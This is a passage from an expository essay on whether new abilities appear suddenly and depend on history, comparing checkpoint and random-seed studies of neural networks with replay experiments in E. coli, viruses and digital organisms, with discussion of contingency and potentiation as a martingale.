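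More direct evidence that learning the patterns causes the delay comes from small networks that the researchers trained on strings of 16 bits. Each output bit depended on three input bits, and the network had to discover which ones. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped in jumps. At one of these jumps, two attention heads began to attend to the right inputs for one output bit. When they pushed the heads towards the right inputs from the start, the flat stretches disappeared and the loss fell smoothly and almost at once.

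Even a single Pythia model learned to copy different sequences at different times, although it used many of the same heads for them. So a score averaged over many sequences would rise more gradually than the model's score on any one. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that these are simple skills in models with fewer than a billion weights, and that more sophisticated capabilities in larger models may behave differently.

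### Gaps between checkpoints

When a skill is absent at one Pythia checkpoint and present at the next, it appeared within 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens of training. If this happened between steps 99,000 and 100,000, w is at most 0.01 and the change is certainly abrupt. Between steps 4,000 and 5,000, w could be as high as 0.25, so the same observation is much weaker evidence of a sudden change.

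Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look like a step. If a skill improves steadily over d steps and the checkpoints are D steps apart, with d smaller than D, the chance that no checkpoint falls within the improvement is

1 − d/D

An improvement that lasts 800 steps has a 20 percent chance of falling entirely between two checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. If the developer tests only every tenth checkpoint, the chance of it falling between two tests rises to 92 percent. Even an improvement that lasts 5,000 steps would then have a 50 percent chance of being missed this way. The graph would show no skill at one test and full skill at the next, as if the model had learned it in a single step. To tell whether the improvement was that sudden, the developer has to test more checkpoints in between, or rerun that stretch of training and save the model more often.

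Comparisons between model sizes have the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest, so any change between those two sizes would look like a jump.

### Jumps hidden in an average

Averaging can make sudden changes look gradual. If a model learns a hundred skills in a hundred separate jumps, spread evenly through training, and each jump lowers the average loss by the same small amount, the loss curve will look like a smooth slope.

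Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by splitting the loss in two ways. First they followed the loss on each token separately and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes. This can still miss a skill, because predicting one token may require several skills that the model learns at different times. So they also split each token's loss by direction in weight space, the space in which every possible setting of the weights is a point. Training moves the network through this space, and any movement is a sum of movements along separate directions. For a single direction,

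change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over time gives a separate loss curve for each token in each direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, since these seemed likely to matter for particular skills.

They tried the method on a network with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer depend on a carry. In 148 + 236, for example, the 8 and the 6 make 14, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, only 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry. When they also split the loss by direction, 97 percent of the tokens in the best group did.

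They then looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, where the average loss had levelled off. They dated a breakthrough to the step t that gives the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the loss curve and Δ is 100 steps. This compares the change over the next 100 steps with the change over the previous 100. By this test, 35.5 percent of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. With randomly chosen directions the figure was only 3.1 percent, so the result depends heavily on which directions the researchers examine.

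The formula identifies when a curve bends most sharply but does not measure how sharp the bend is, and even a very smooth curve has a sharpest bend. The 35.5 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence of abruptness than the curves themselves. Some of the curves drop suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changes smoothly.

A drop along one direction is also not necessarily a new ability. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a second network on Wikipedia, and in it, movement in one direction improved predictions for one kind of noun phrase but worsened them for a similar kind. Changes in other directions can also offset a sudden change in one direction, so a network may change abruptly inside without an abrupt change in performance.

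The method is hard to apply to large models because it requires very frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. For the addition network, the researchers computed the loss every 20 steps, 50 times as often as most Pythia runs saved a checkpoint.

### Which citrate event was sudden?

The citrate users are a hard case for any definition of suddenness, because different measures changed at different times:

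| Measure | When it changed | Relative width (w) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA of the first citrate user | In a single cell division, by generation 31,500 | About 0.00003 |
| Growth on citrate | Improved from generation 31,500 to at least 33,000 | At least 0.05 |
| Cloudiness of the restarted flask | Within three weeks of generation 33,000 | At most 0.004 |

The change in the DNA was by far the most abrupt. Blount and colleagues concentrated on it partly because it produced a discrete change, from cells that could not use citrate to cells that could. The cloudiness also changed abruptly, but growth on citrate improved gradually between the change in the DNA and the change in cloudiness.

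The share of citrate users in the population does not fit the definition, because it rose, fell and rose again, so it has no single start and finish. Baherwani and colleagues' search would be unreliable on a history like this, because it assumes a skill never disappears once it appears.

The sudden event was the duplication if "sudden" describes the ability's first appearance, or the later boom if it describes the effect on the population. A researcher who measured only cloudiness would have missed the duplication, but a test for growth on citrate could have detected the ability while citrate users were still rare.

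Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the time scale. Barrick and Lenski point out that even ordinary adaptation can look like a series of steps when researchers measure fitness very precisely over short periods, because a single mutation with a large effect noticeably raises average fitness as it spreads. Over tens of thousands of generations, the same steps blend into a smooth curve.

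## What it means for an outcome to depend on history

An outcome is contingent if it depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. A trait that appears suddenly isn't necessarily contingent, because it may be bound to appear eventually in every population. Growth on citrate may not be inevitable, since eleven of Lenski's twelve populations have not evolved it in more than 80,000 generations in the same medium.

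The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency a central question in biology with his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, which he called "replaying life's tape". His main example was the animals of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when many new body forms arose and most soon died out. One of the survivors was *Pikaia*, the earliest known relative of the vertebrates and possibly an ancestor of humans. Gould thought the extinctions worked more like a lottery, so many replays would have had no *Pikaia* and no humans. If the survivors had simply been better adapted, every replay would have produced the same ones.

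### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency, as Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, and he described the replay in two ways. Sometimes the tape restarted from an identical point, and sometimes from a point at which someone had slightly altered an early event. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two separate claims behind these descriptions:

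- **Unpredictability:** populations that start in the same state, in the same environment, can end up with different outcomes.
- **Causal dependence:** populations that start in different states end up with different outcomes, even in the same environment.

A marble resting at the bottom of a bowl has neither property. It could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its final position doesn't show where it started. Whales do carry traces of their past. Like fish, they have no legs, but they still have the remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

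The two claims are compatible, and Beatty suggests combining them. In a contingent sequence, the earlier states are necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but do not guarantee it.

In *Historicity in biology* (2009), another philosopher, Eric Cyr Desjardins, started from the idea that historical processes retain information about their past. He later combined the two claims in terms of probability. *Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) summarizes his three conditions: there were several possible pasts, there are several possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome depends on which past occurred. Suppose a population has a 50 percent chance of acquiring one mutation and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of then evolving a trait that requires it. The trait therefore has a 25 percent chance of evolving. If some earlier event cuts the chance of the first mutation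 to 20 percent, the chance of the trait falls to 10 percent.

A likely outcome can meet these conditions. For example, an event that raises the chance of a trait from 80 to 99 percent makes the trait both dependent on history and easier to predict.

Desjardins also distinguished dependence on initial conditions from path dependence, in which later events and their order change the probabilities too. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, uses Lenski's citrate users as an example of path dependence. The twelve populations had the same initial conditions, so the difference between them must have come from later events. Order mattered too, because the *gltA* mutation worsened growth on acetate in the ancestor but improved it after other mutations had accumulated.

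An outcome can also depend on past events without depending on their order. The political scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", and illustrates it with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. After two maroon draws and one brown draw, in any order, the urn holds three maroon balls and two brown ones, so the next draw has a 60 percent chance of being maroon. After one maroon draw and two brown draws, the chance is 40 percent.

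### Populations with the same past and with different pasts

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment. Biologists have since performed small versions of it, using several designs besides restarting evolution from intermediate points, as Blount did.

In a parallel replay experiment, initially identical populations evolve under identical conditions. Lenski's twelve populations are the best-known example. Any differences between the populations must come from chance events after the start, so this design tests how unpredictable evolution is.

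In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve separately and then move to a common environment. If the effects of their separate pasts persist there, the outcome is causally dependent on history. In an early example, researchers took one clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used each clone to found three new populations on maltose, a different sugar. At first, the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations those differences had mostly disappeared.

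Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species of bacteria, viruses and more complex organisms. Thirty-five of the studies used parallel replays, 14 used historical differences and five restarted evolution from intermediate points; some used more than one design. They chose the studies for variety and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, so the survey can reveal broad patterns but not how often evolution repeats itself.

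All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, and most reached similar fitness. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, but seldom at the same DNA letter. Populations with similar fitness in their own flasks also often differed when researchers tested them on other foods. How repeatable evolution is therefore depends on whether we compare fitness, traits, mutated genes or exact mutations.

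Larger differences sometimes appeared too. In one experiment, five populations of algae adapted to high levels of carbon dioxide in two starkly different ways.

The survey also suggested that populations are less likely to converge the longer they have evolved apart and the more their earlier environments differed. In nature, too, closely related species evolve similar features more often than distant ones do. But biologists usually notice convergence after it has happened, and they rarely know how many other species faced the same conditions without evolving the feature. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows how many populations there were.

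### Later experiments

*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (Karkare, Lai and colleagues, 2021) describes a parallel experiment that shows how populations can reach the same fitness by different routes. *E. coli* has a repressor protein that keeps its genes for using lactose switched off until lactose is present. In the ancestor, a mutation that disables the repressor leaves these genes on all the time and shortens the pause before growth on lactose from 5.0 hours to 3.9. Such mutations are common and useful, but after 8,000 generations in environments with lactose, eight of 24 populations had no detectable repressor mutation.

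Bad luck was unlikely to explain why the mutation took over in only half of the experimental populations. Computer simulations predicted that it would take over in 91.5 percent of populations, even when the simulated populations were hundreds of times smaller than the real ones. The mutation also had not become less likely to occur in the eight populations without it.

The researchers then inserted the mutation into evolved bacteria. It gave an advantage of 8 to 10 percent in populations where it had taken over, but an average disadvantage of about 7 percent in the eight where it was missing. Those eight had already shortened the pause in some other way and were just as fit as the others. So whether the repressor mutation took over depended on a population's history, but populations reached high fitness regardless of that history.

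Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, found longer-lasting effects of history with the other design. They took ten strains that had adapted to 42.2 °C over 2,000 generations, five through mutations in the gene *rpoB* and five through mutations in the gene *rho*. They founded six populations from each strain and let them evolve at 19 °C for 1,000 generations. On average, the *rho* populations ended up 6.4 percent fitter than the original ancestor, and the *rpoB* populations only 1.0 percent fitter. The two groups also acquired helpful mutations in different sets of genes.

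The fitness comparison leaves out the six populations, out of 60, that went extinct. All six descended from two of the *rpoB* strains, so survival at 19 °C may also have depended on history.

Earlier experiments of this kind had found that history had weaker genetic effects. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016), bacteria spent 1,000 generations on one of four foods and then another 1,000 in the same new environment. Batarseh and colleagues report that the bacteria's fitness still reflected their past but that their new mutations did not. The strains from 42.2 °C had evolved apart for twice as long as these bacteria, which fits the pattern in the survey, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

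Evolution can be very repeatable even when later mutations depend on earlier ones. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, sequenced bacteria from five populations that had received no new food for six years. Excluding lineages with unusually high mutation rates, about 88 percent of the mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, although those places make up less than 6 percent of the genome. About a third of the places that mutated repeatedly tended to mutate together with some other place. In most of these pairs, one mutation always came first, as it would if the later mutation helped only after the earlier one. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not rerun evolution with and without the earlier mutations.

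### Neural networks with different seeds

The nearest equivalent of a parallel replay in neural networks is to train one design with many random seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did with hundreds of small transformers. In one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task feasible, they had the networks write the answer backwards and gave them hints about the position of each digit. They used 200 seeds for each network size.

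At many sizes the scores fell into two groups, with some networks handling the longer numbers well and others failing. The smallest networks all failed. A successful group first appeared when the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads in each layer. Beyond that point, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

The most common score, however, jumped from low to high once successful runs outnumbered failures. The jump came at a larger size than the one at which success first became possible, so it does not mark the minimum size the task requires.

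In a second task, the researchers trained networks to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. They trained 250 networks of each size, each from a different random seed. When they plotted each seed's scores against network size, one seed's scores jumped sharply and another's followed a nearly straight line. But the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each line connects scores from networks with unrelated random starts.

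Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a score that changes smoothly, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The addition networks still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. In the counting task, the failures were more spread out.

Tests on familiar examples could miss the difference completely. One-layer counting networks performed almost perfectly on sequences of the length they had trained on, but all of them failed on the longer sequences.

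Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exams. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

When exam questions made up 5 percent of the training mixture, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored close to zero on the exam. At 10 percent, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or higher. The loss on exam questions also showed separate groups at 10 percent, but the ordinary training loss did not, so a developer who looked only at the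 training loss would not have known which models could do the exam.

The experiment is weaker evidence about full training runs, because the copies shared nearly all their weights at the start and the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer. It does show that a small random difference late in training can determine whether a model regains a skill.

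A new seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If networks trained with different seeds turn out differently, the result could therefore reflect what Desjardins calls initial conditions, path dependence or both. *Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* argues similarly that showing life could have turned out differently is not enough to support Gould's view, because his view also depends on which process made the difference. To tell the two apart in networks, researchers would have to vary the starting weights and the data order separately.

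### If the present contains everything that matters

There is a serious objection to calling training historical at all. A full checkpoint, together with the remaining data and the training recipe, determines how likely each possible future is. If s is this full state, then

P(outcome | s and everything before s) = P(outcome | s)

Once someone knows s, further facts about the past do not improve the prediction. Similarly, anyone who can count the balls in Page's urn does not need to know which were drawn earlier. The same is true of bacteria, as long as the state includes the whole population and its surroundings.

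The equation is correct, but the past still matters because it produced the state, and a different past might have produced a different one. In the lactose experiment, earlier mutations affected later evolution only through the DNA the cells carried, but they still determined whether the repressor mutation would help or harm. History would be irrelevant only if every past led to the same future, as with the marble.

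The past is also useful for prediction because observers rarely know the full state in any meaningful sense. A developer has every weight in a checkpoint but often sees only test scores, and models with the same score can be in different states. Suppose that half the models that score zero on a task are in a state with an 80 percent chance of learning it by the end of training, while the other half have a 5 percent chance. Someone who knows only the score should put the chance at

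0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5 percent

Now suppose that 90 percent of models that saw a certain kind of data early on are in the more promising state. Learning that a model saw this data raises the estimate to 72.5 percent, although its score is still zero. If a better test could tell the two states apart, knowing that the model saw the data would no longer improve the estimate.

Training may not involve real chance. If the hardware and software behave identically, running the same seed twice gives the same model, so the probability that a particular run succeeds is either zero or one. Beatty and his co-authors have argued that history really matters only in a world that is not deterministic. Ereshefsky and Turner disagree. They think people need historical explanations because they lack information, and would need them even if every event were determined.

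Their view suits neural networks better, because a probability across seeds is well defined even when each seed has a fixed result. The researcher must specify what varies, however, because the share of successes among runs with new starting weights can differ from the share among runs that continue from one checkpoint with reordered data.

In a later essay, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty objects to replays that start from an altered past. He argues that in a deterministic world the alteration would take something like a miracle, because nothing could have caused it. Training avoids this difficulty because anyone can change the seed, and people routinely train models with different seeds.

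### Whether a skill appears and when

Two runs can acquire a skill at different times even if both are certain to acquire it. Page makes a related distinction between processes in which the past affects the next outcome and processes in which it affects the long-run result. His example is an urn of maroon and brown balls. If each ball drawn goes back with one of the other colour, the chance of drawing maroon next depends on earlier draws, but the urn always tends towards half maroon and half brown. If the added ball matches the one drawn, early luck can shift the balance permanently.

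In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models with 160 million weights, for example, the seed affected when the copying skill appeared but not whether it appeared. A test halfway through training might still have found the skill in some models but not others.

Unless an end point is stated, it is hard to distinguish an outcome that never happens from one that has not happened yet. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks for at most 30,000 steps and their counting networks for at most 10,000, so a failure means only that the network had not learned the skill by then. Similarly, the eleven populations that cannot use citrate have not evolved the ability so far, but their experiment is still running.

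Differences in when runs acquire a skill do not by themselves show that the past matters. If a skill had a 1 percent chance of appearing in each thousand steps, whatever had happened before, about 63 percent of runs would have it after 100,000 steps and 37 percent would not, although every run had the same chance throughout. A constant, low chance of this kind is the rare-mutation explanation that Blount's replays tested against contingency.

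### Are larger models more repeatable?

If a fraction p of runs succeeds, the chance that two independent runs turn out the same way is

p² + (1 − p)²

If each training run succeeds independently with probability p, two runs have the same outcome 82 percent of the time when p is 0.1, 50 percent when p is 0.5, and 82 percent again when p is 0.9. So if larger models succeed more often, repeatability falls with model size until p reaches 0.5, then rises. Very small models can be highly repeatable because all their runs fail.

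Zhao and colleagues' results mostly follow this pattern, with one clear exception:

| Task | Smaller networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding longer numbers | All fail | Most succeed, but some fail |
| Counting further | All fail with one layer | No failing group at the largest sizes |
| Multiple-choice exams, with 10 percent exam questions in training | Split into two groups | All score around chance or better |
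| Turning statements into questions | Scores cluster around 70 percent, and a few networks reach 100 percent | Most score 100 percent, but some score zero |

Even in counting, making four-layer networks wider first lowered the share of successful runs and then raised it. The successful networks kept improving throughout, so the average fell temporarily only because more runs failed.

The exception is the last task, in which networks had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, which produces nonsense here. The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, so a network could not learn from them which one to use. Other sentences in the data favored one rule or the other.

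When 90 percent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the simpler one. Extra layers made most networks more consistent but made them differ more from one another. Even when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the wrong one.

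So separately trained copies of a larger model are likely to all learn a skill when greater size makes success nearly certain, but they may still learn different solutions when the training data allow more than one. Zhao and colleagues' evidence for this comes from small networks and from partly reset models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model from scratch to see how often they would differ.

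## Potentiation: earlier changes that make a trait likely

A run that starts with poor odds can become almost certain to succeed long before anyone sees the result. The success rate measured from the start of an experiment does not show when the odds improved, or whether they improved gradually. Blount's replays suggested that growth on citrate had been potentiated in this way.

### Measuring potential

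Choose an outcome X and an end point T. The potential at time t is

P_t = Pr(X by T | state at t)

The state again means everything that affects what happens next, including what an observer cannot see. Researchers estimate P_t by restarting the process from that state many times, with fresh randomness each time, and counting the successes.

A potentiating event is a change that raises P_t before X exists, while an actualizing event is the change that first produces X. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) illustrates the difference with the example of getting a job. It is easy to say when someone started work, but much harder to measure how earlier events affected their chances of getting the offer and accepting it.

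A mutation that recurs in successful lineages did not necessarily raise their potential. It may have hitchhiked with a useful mutation, it may be the actualizing mutation itself, or it may have been likely to occur anyway. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, do not count a change as potentiating if it was already likely, however much it helps, because the earlier potential already included its expected benefit. If a change has probability q and the potential beforehand is P, the potential afterwards can be at most P/q. A change with a 90 percent chance of happening can therefore raise a potential of 30 percent to no more than 33 percent.

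### Why every successful run shows a rise

Suppose the potential is now 10 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that a certain mutation spreads in the next generation, which would raise the potential to 42 percent. If the mutation does not spread, the potential must fall to 2 percent, because

0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10

The same holds for any number of possible next states. The chance of success from here is the chance of reaching each next state times the chance of success from that state, all added together. So the expected next value of the potential is its present value:

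E[P_(t+1) | state at t] = P_t

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The identity holds only if the replays follow the original process and stop at the original end point.

The average potential across all runs stays constant, but anyone who studies only the successful runs will see it rise. In the example, 84 percent of the eventual successes come from runs in which the mutation spread, so the average potential of the successful runs jumps from 10 percent to about 36 percent in one generation.

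Ferguson and Lalejini evolved 1,000 populations of small computer programs, and three of them solved the problem they were given. The potential at the start was therefore about 0.3 percent, and in each of those three populations it had to reach 100 percent by the time the solution appeared. The rise alone proves very little, because even if the trait needed only one rare mutation and no preparation, the potential would jump to 100 percent when that mutation produced the trait. It is more informative to ask how long before the trait the potential rose, in how many steps, and whether anything visible changed at the same time.

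The identity also limits how many runs can ever have a high potential. Of the runs that reach 50 percent, at least half should go on to succeed. If only 0.3 percent of all runs succeed, no more than 0.6 percent can ever have reached 50 percent. In general, the chance that a run's potential ever reaches a level c is at most

P_0 / c

where P_0 is the potential at the start. So when an outcome is rare, a high potential for it is nearly as rare. At the other extreme, if all of 50 populations solve a problem, the potential was already close to 100 percent at the start and replays have almost nothing to find.

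None of this applies directly to the citrate replays, because each ran for a fixed number of generations from its starting point. A flask replay lasted about 3,700 generations, so one that started later also ended later. The chance of success within the next 3,700 generations can rise over time in every population, for example if all of them eventually acquire the same necessary mutation.

Running every replay for the same length of time did suit Blount's test of the rare-mutation explanation, though. With a fixed end point, later replays would have produced the trait less often simply because they had less time. In the earlier example, where a skill has a constant 1 percent chance of appearing in each thousand steps, the potential is 63 percent at the start. If the skill has not appeared by halfway through the run, the potential has fallen to about 40 percent.

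### Three populations that solved a problem

Ferguson and Lalejini used genetic programming, a technique that evolves computer programs through mutation and selection. Each population had 500 programs and 200 generations to solve the simple task of labeling a whole number as small if below 1,000, large if above 2,000, and neither otherwise. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it got right. A full solution also had to pass 1,000 further cases not used in selection. More than half of the populations (529) finished with a best score of exactly 75 percent.

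The researchers then reran the three successful populations from their original seeds, which reproduced them exactly, and this time saved the whole population at every generation. They ran 100 replays from each generation up to the solution, about 37,000 in all. Every replay stopped at generation 200, as the original runs had, so the identity applies.

In the first population, the best score jumped from 48 to 75 percent at generation 28, but the potential hardly changed. At generation 39, the potential rose from 1 to 40 percent while the best score stayed at 75. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, although the original population did not find the solution until generation 75. Someone tracking only the scores would have missed the change at generation 39 that made the solution much more likely.

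In the second population, potential rose from 5 to 62 percent at generation 93. This change was faintly visible, because the best score rose from 75 to 76 percent at the same time. The population solved the problem 27 generations later. In the third population, the best score passed 75 percent without any increase in potential, and for a time potential fell substantially. The score then stuck at 99 percent, apparently one small step from success, until a single late event both raised the potential and produced the solution, so there was no advance preparation to detect.

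Estimates from 100 replays are rough. If the true potential is 0.3 percent, 100 replays will produce no successes about three times out of four, so the study could not have detected small changes in potential near the start. The jumps to 40 and 62 percent are far too large to be noise.

The cause of those jumps is less clear. In the second population, two mutations occurred at that point in the ancestry of the successful programs, and the researchers have not yet tested them separately. In the first population, no mutation occurred in that ancestry at generation 39. The cause may have been a change in which other programs survived, or in how many copies the future winners left. Replays that started from a single ancestor would have missed it, because that ancestor was the same before and after the jump.

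### How digital organisms came to learn

Ferguson and Ofria studied a more complex trait, a simple form of associative learning, in Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each program had to follow a path by reading a number at every step and choosing a move. The numbers that meant "left" and "right" were random and changed with each new program, so a program could not inherit them and had to learn and remember them during its lifetime.

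Only 16 of 200 populations evolved this ability and kept it. Most of the others evolved programs that always guessed the same turn and backed up when they were wrong.

The researchers replayed four successful lineages. They ran 50 replays from every fiftieth step in each lineage, where a step is a parent and offspring that differ genetically, and then 50 from every single step in the stretch where potential had risen most. In all four, one step raised the potential by between 36 and 64 percentage points:

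| Lineage | Immediate effect on fitness | What the key step changed | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Made an instruction redundant, so that a later mutation could replace it | 53 |
| B | Helpful | Made the program turn left earlier and avoid an endless loop | 91 |
| C | Harmful | Changed how the program compared numbers | 26 |
| D | None | Added a comparison that had no use yet | 8 |

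The largest rise, 64 points, came from the harmful mutation in lineage C. Until then, the program had distinguished left from right by checking which number was smaller, which worked only half the time. The mutation replaced this with a check for whether two numbers were equal, which at first wrecked the program's partial ability to learn. The next step restored some fitness, and six steps after the harmful mutation, another mutation combined with it to improve fitness greatly.

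Counting how many further mutations would produce learning does not reliably identify such a mutation. The count would have revealed the mutation in lineage D, where the number of ways to reach learning within two mutations rose from under 800 to over 100,000, but in lineage C the number fell.

Potential could also be lost. In lineage A, an earlier mutation had raised it above 50 percent, but 48 steps later it was back to 20 percent. The program had contained code that stored the number for a left turn. Nothing used that code yet, so selection did not preserve it, and later mutations broke it.

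To save computing time, the researchers chose the three shortest successful lineages and the shortest that had passed through the guess-and-back-up strategy, so these four were not a random sample. Ferguson's much larger follow-up, *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (2024), made the paths fully random, which made learning harder to evolve. He needed 4,000 populations to get 50 successes, and he replayed all 50.

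The largest single-step rise in each of the 50 lineages ranged from 20 to 88 points and averaged 42. Ferguson reports that all 50 rises were statistically significant, but he tested the largest of roughly 50 steps in each lineage as if it were the only one. With 50 replays per step and a potential near one half, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 20 points somewhere among those steps. A standard correction for 50 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, and 32 of the 50 lineages still meet it. Large sudden rises are therefore common in this system, though perhaps not universal.

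In 28 of the 50 lineages, the key step made no significant difference to fitness, and in 15 of those the programs before and after it performed identically in all 100 trials. The step raised fitness in 21 lineages and lowered it in one, by less than 1 percent, so the damaging mutation in lineage C seems to have been unusual. The program's general strategy stayed the same in 43 lineages. Ferguson found no sign that would identify a potentiating mutation as it happened, although he could have measured things other than fitness and strategy.

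Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. In seven of them the potential never exceeded 6 percent, but in one it reached 46 percent and then fell. With a starting potential of 1.25 percent, at most 2.7 percent of all runs should ever get that high. His sample was more likely to include an unusual history, though, because he chose two lineages from each of five kinds of failure, three of them rare. The limit is also only approximate, because his replays started from identical copies of one program instead of the original mixed population.

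### Bacteria that won from behind

Potential can also explain which of two competing lineages wins. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, took four clones from the generation 500 sample of one of Lenski's populations. Two carried mutations that later took over, and two came from lineages that later died out. The eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have disappeared within about 350 generations.

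To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each clone and let them evolve separately for 883 generations, roughly as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original flask. When they then competed the descendants against each other, those of the eventual winners were now about 2.1 percent fitter on average. The winners were more evolvable, meaning they could be expected to gain more fitness in a given time. Evolvability resembles potential but concerns an amount of improvement instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

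The researchers traced part of the difference to the gene *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils and therefore how active many other genes are. The eventual winners and losers both had mutations in *topA*, at neighbouring positions in the protein. In the replays, 6 of the 20 populations founded by eventual winners acquired a mutation in another gene, *spoT*, while none of the 20 founded by eventual losers did. When the researchers put a *spoT* mutation into the ancestor, it raised fitness by about 9 percent. It helped just as much when combined with the winners' version of *topA*, but had little or no benefit with the losers' version.

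So the losers' mutation had given them a faster early gain but made *spoT* mutations useless to them, while the winners' mutation had made *spoT* mutations no more useful than before. Blount (American Scientist, 2017) describes mutations as opening or closing avenues of later evolution, and here the decisive mutation closed one for the losers.

This explains only part of the result, since most of the winners' replays had no *spoT* mutation. The researchers also evolved the two groups separately and never reran the competition between them. We therefore still don't know how likely the winners were, as of generation 500, to take over the flask, although their greater evolvability clearly improved their chances.

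### A virus whose potential depended on its host

Most replay studies have looked for potentiating mutations in the organism that acquires the trait. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that a change in the environment or in another species could also make the trait more likely. Experiments with the virus phage lambda provide an example.

The virus infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. In 2012 Justin Meyer and colleagues reported that about a quarter of their virus populations had also evolved the ability to use a second protein, OmpF, which requires four mutations. The new ability appeared after the bacteria had become resistant by making less LamB, so it looked like a direct response to that resistance.

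Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, found that the sequence began earlier. They reconstructed the virus's evolution in one of Meyer's populations and competed successive versions of it on the original bacteria and on resistant ones. The first mutation on the path to OmpF helped the virus only on the original bacteria, and the second helped only on the resistant ones. Resistance gave the bacteria no clear advantage against the original virus, but became more valuable as the virus improved.

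If the order matters, bacteria that are resistant from the outset should prevent the virus from gaining the new ability. Gupta and colleagues tested this by starting new populations from different combinations of virus and host:

| Virus at the start | Bacteria at the start | Populations that evolved to use OmpF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 of 12 |
| Original | Resistant | 0 of 12 |
| One or two mutations short of using OmpF | Resistant | 16 of 24 |

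On its own, the difference between three successes and none could easily be due to chance. But if the true rate were one in four, as Meyer's experiments suggest, the chance of seeing no successes in 12 populations would be only 3 percent. The competition experiments also give a reason for the failure, since they found that the virus's first mutation was a disadvantage on resistant bacteria. The 16 successes show that resistance is no obstacle once the virus has made its early changes.

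The same host change therefore seems to lower the virus's potential if it comes first and raise it if it comes later. A frozen sample of the virus alone would not be enough to measure this potential, because the original virus had about a one in four chance of gaining the new ability with one host and little or no chance with the other.

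## Hidden preparation inside neural networks

A network's test scores can stay flat for thousands of training steps while its weights keep changing. Some of those changes may prepare the network for a later jump in scores. Researchers look for them with progress measures, which are quantities computed from the model that change steadily while its scores stay flat.

### Grokking

The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes to new examples only much later. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported it in small transformers trained on tasks such as arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out what such a network had learned.

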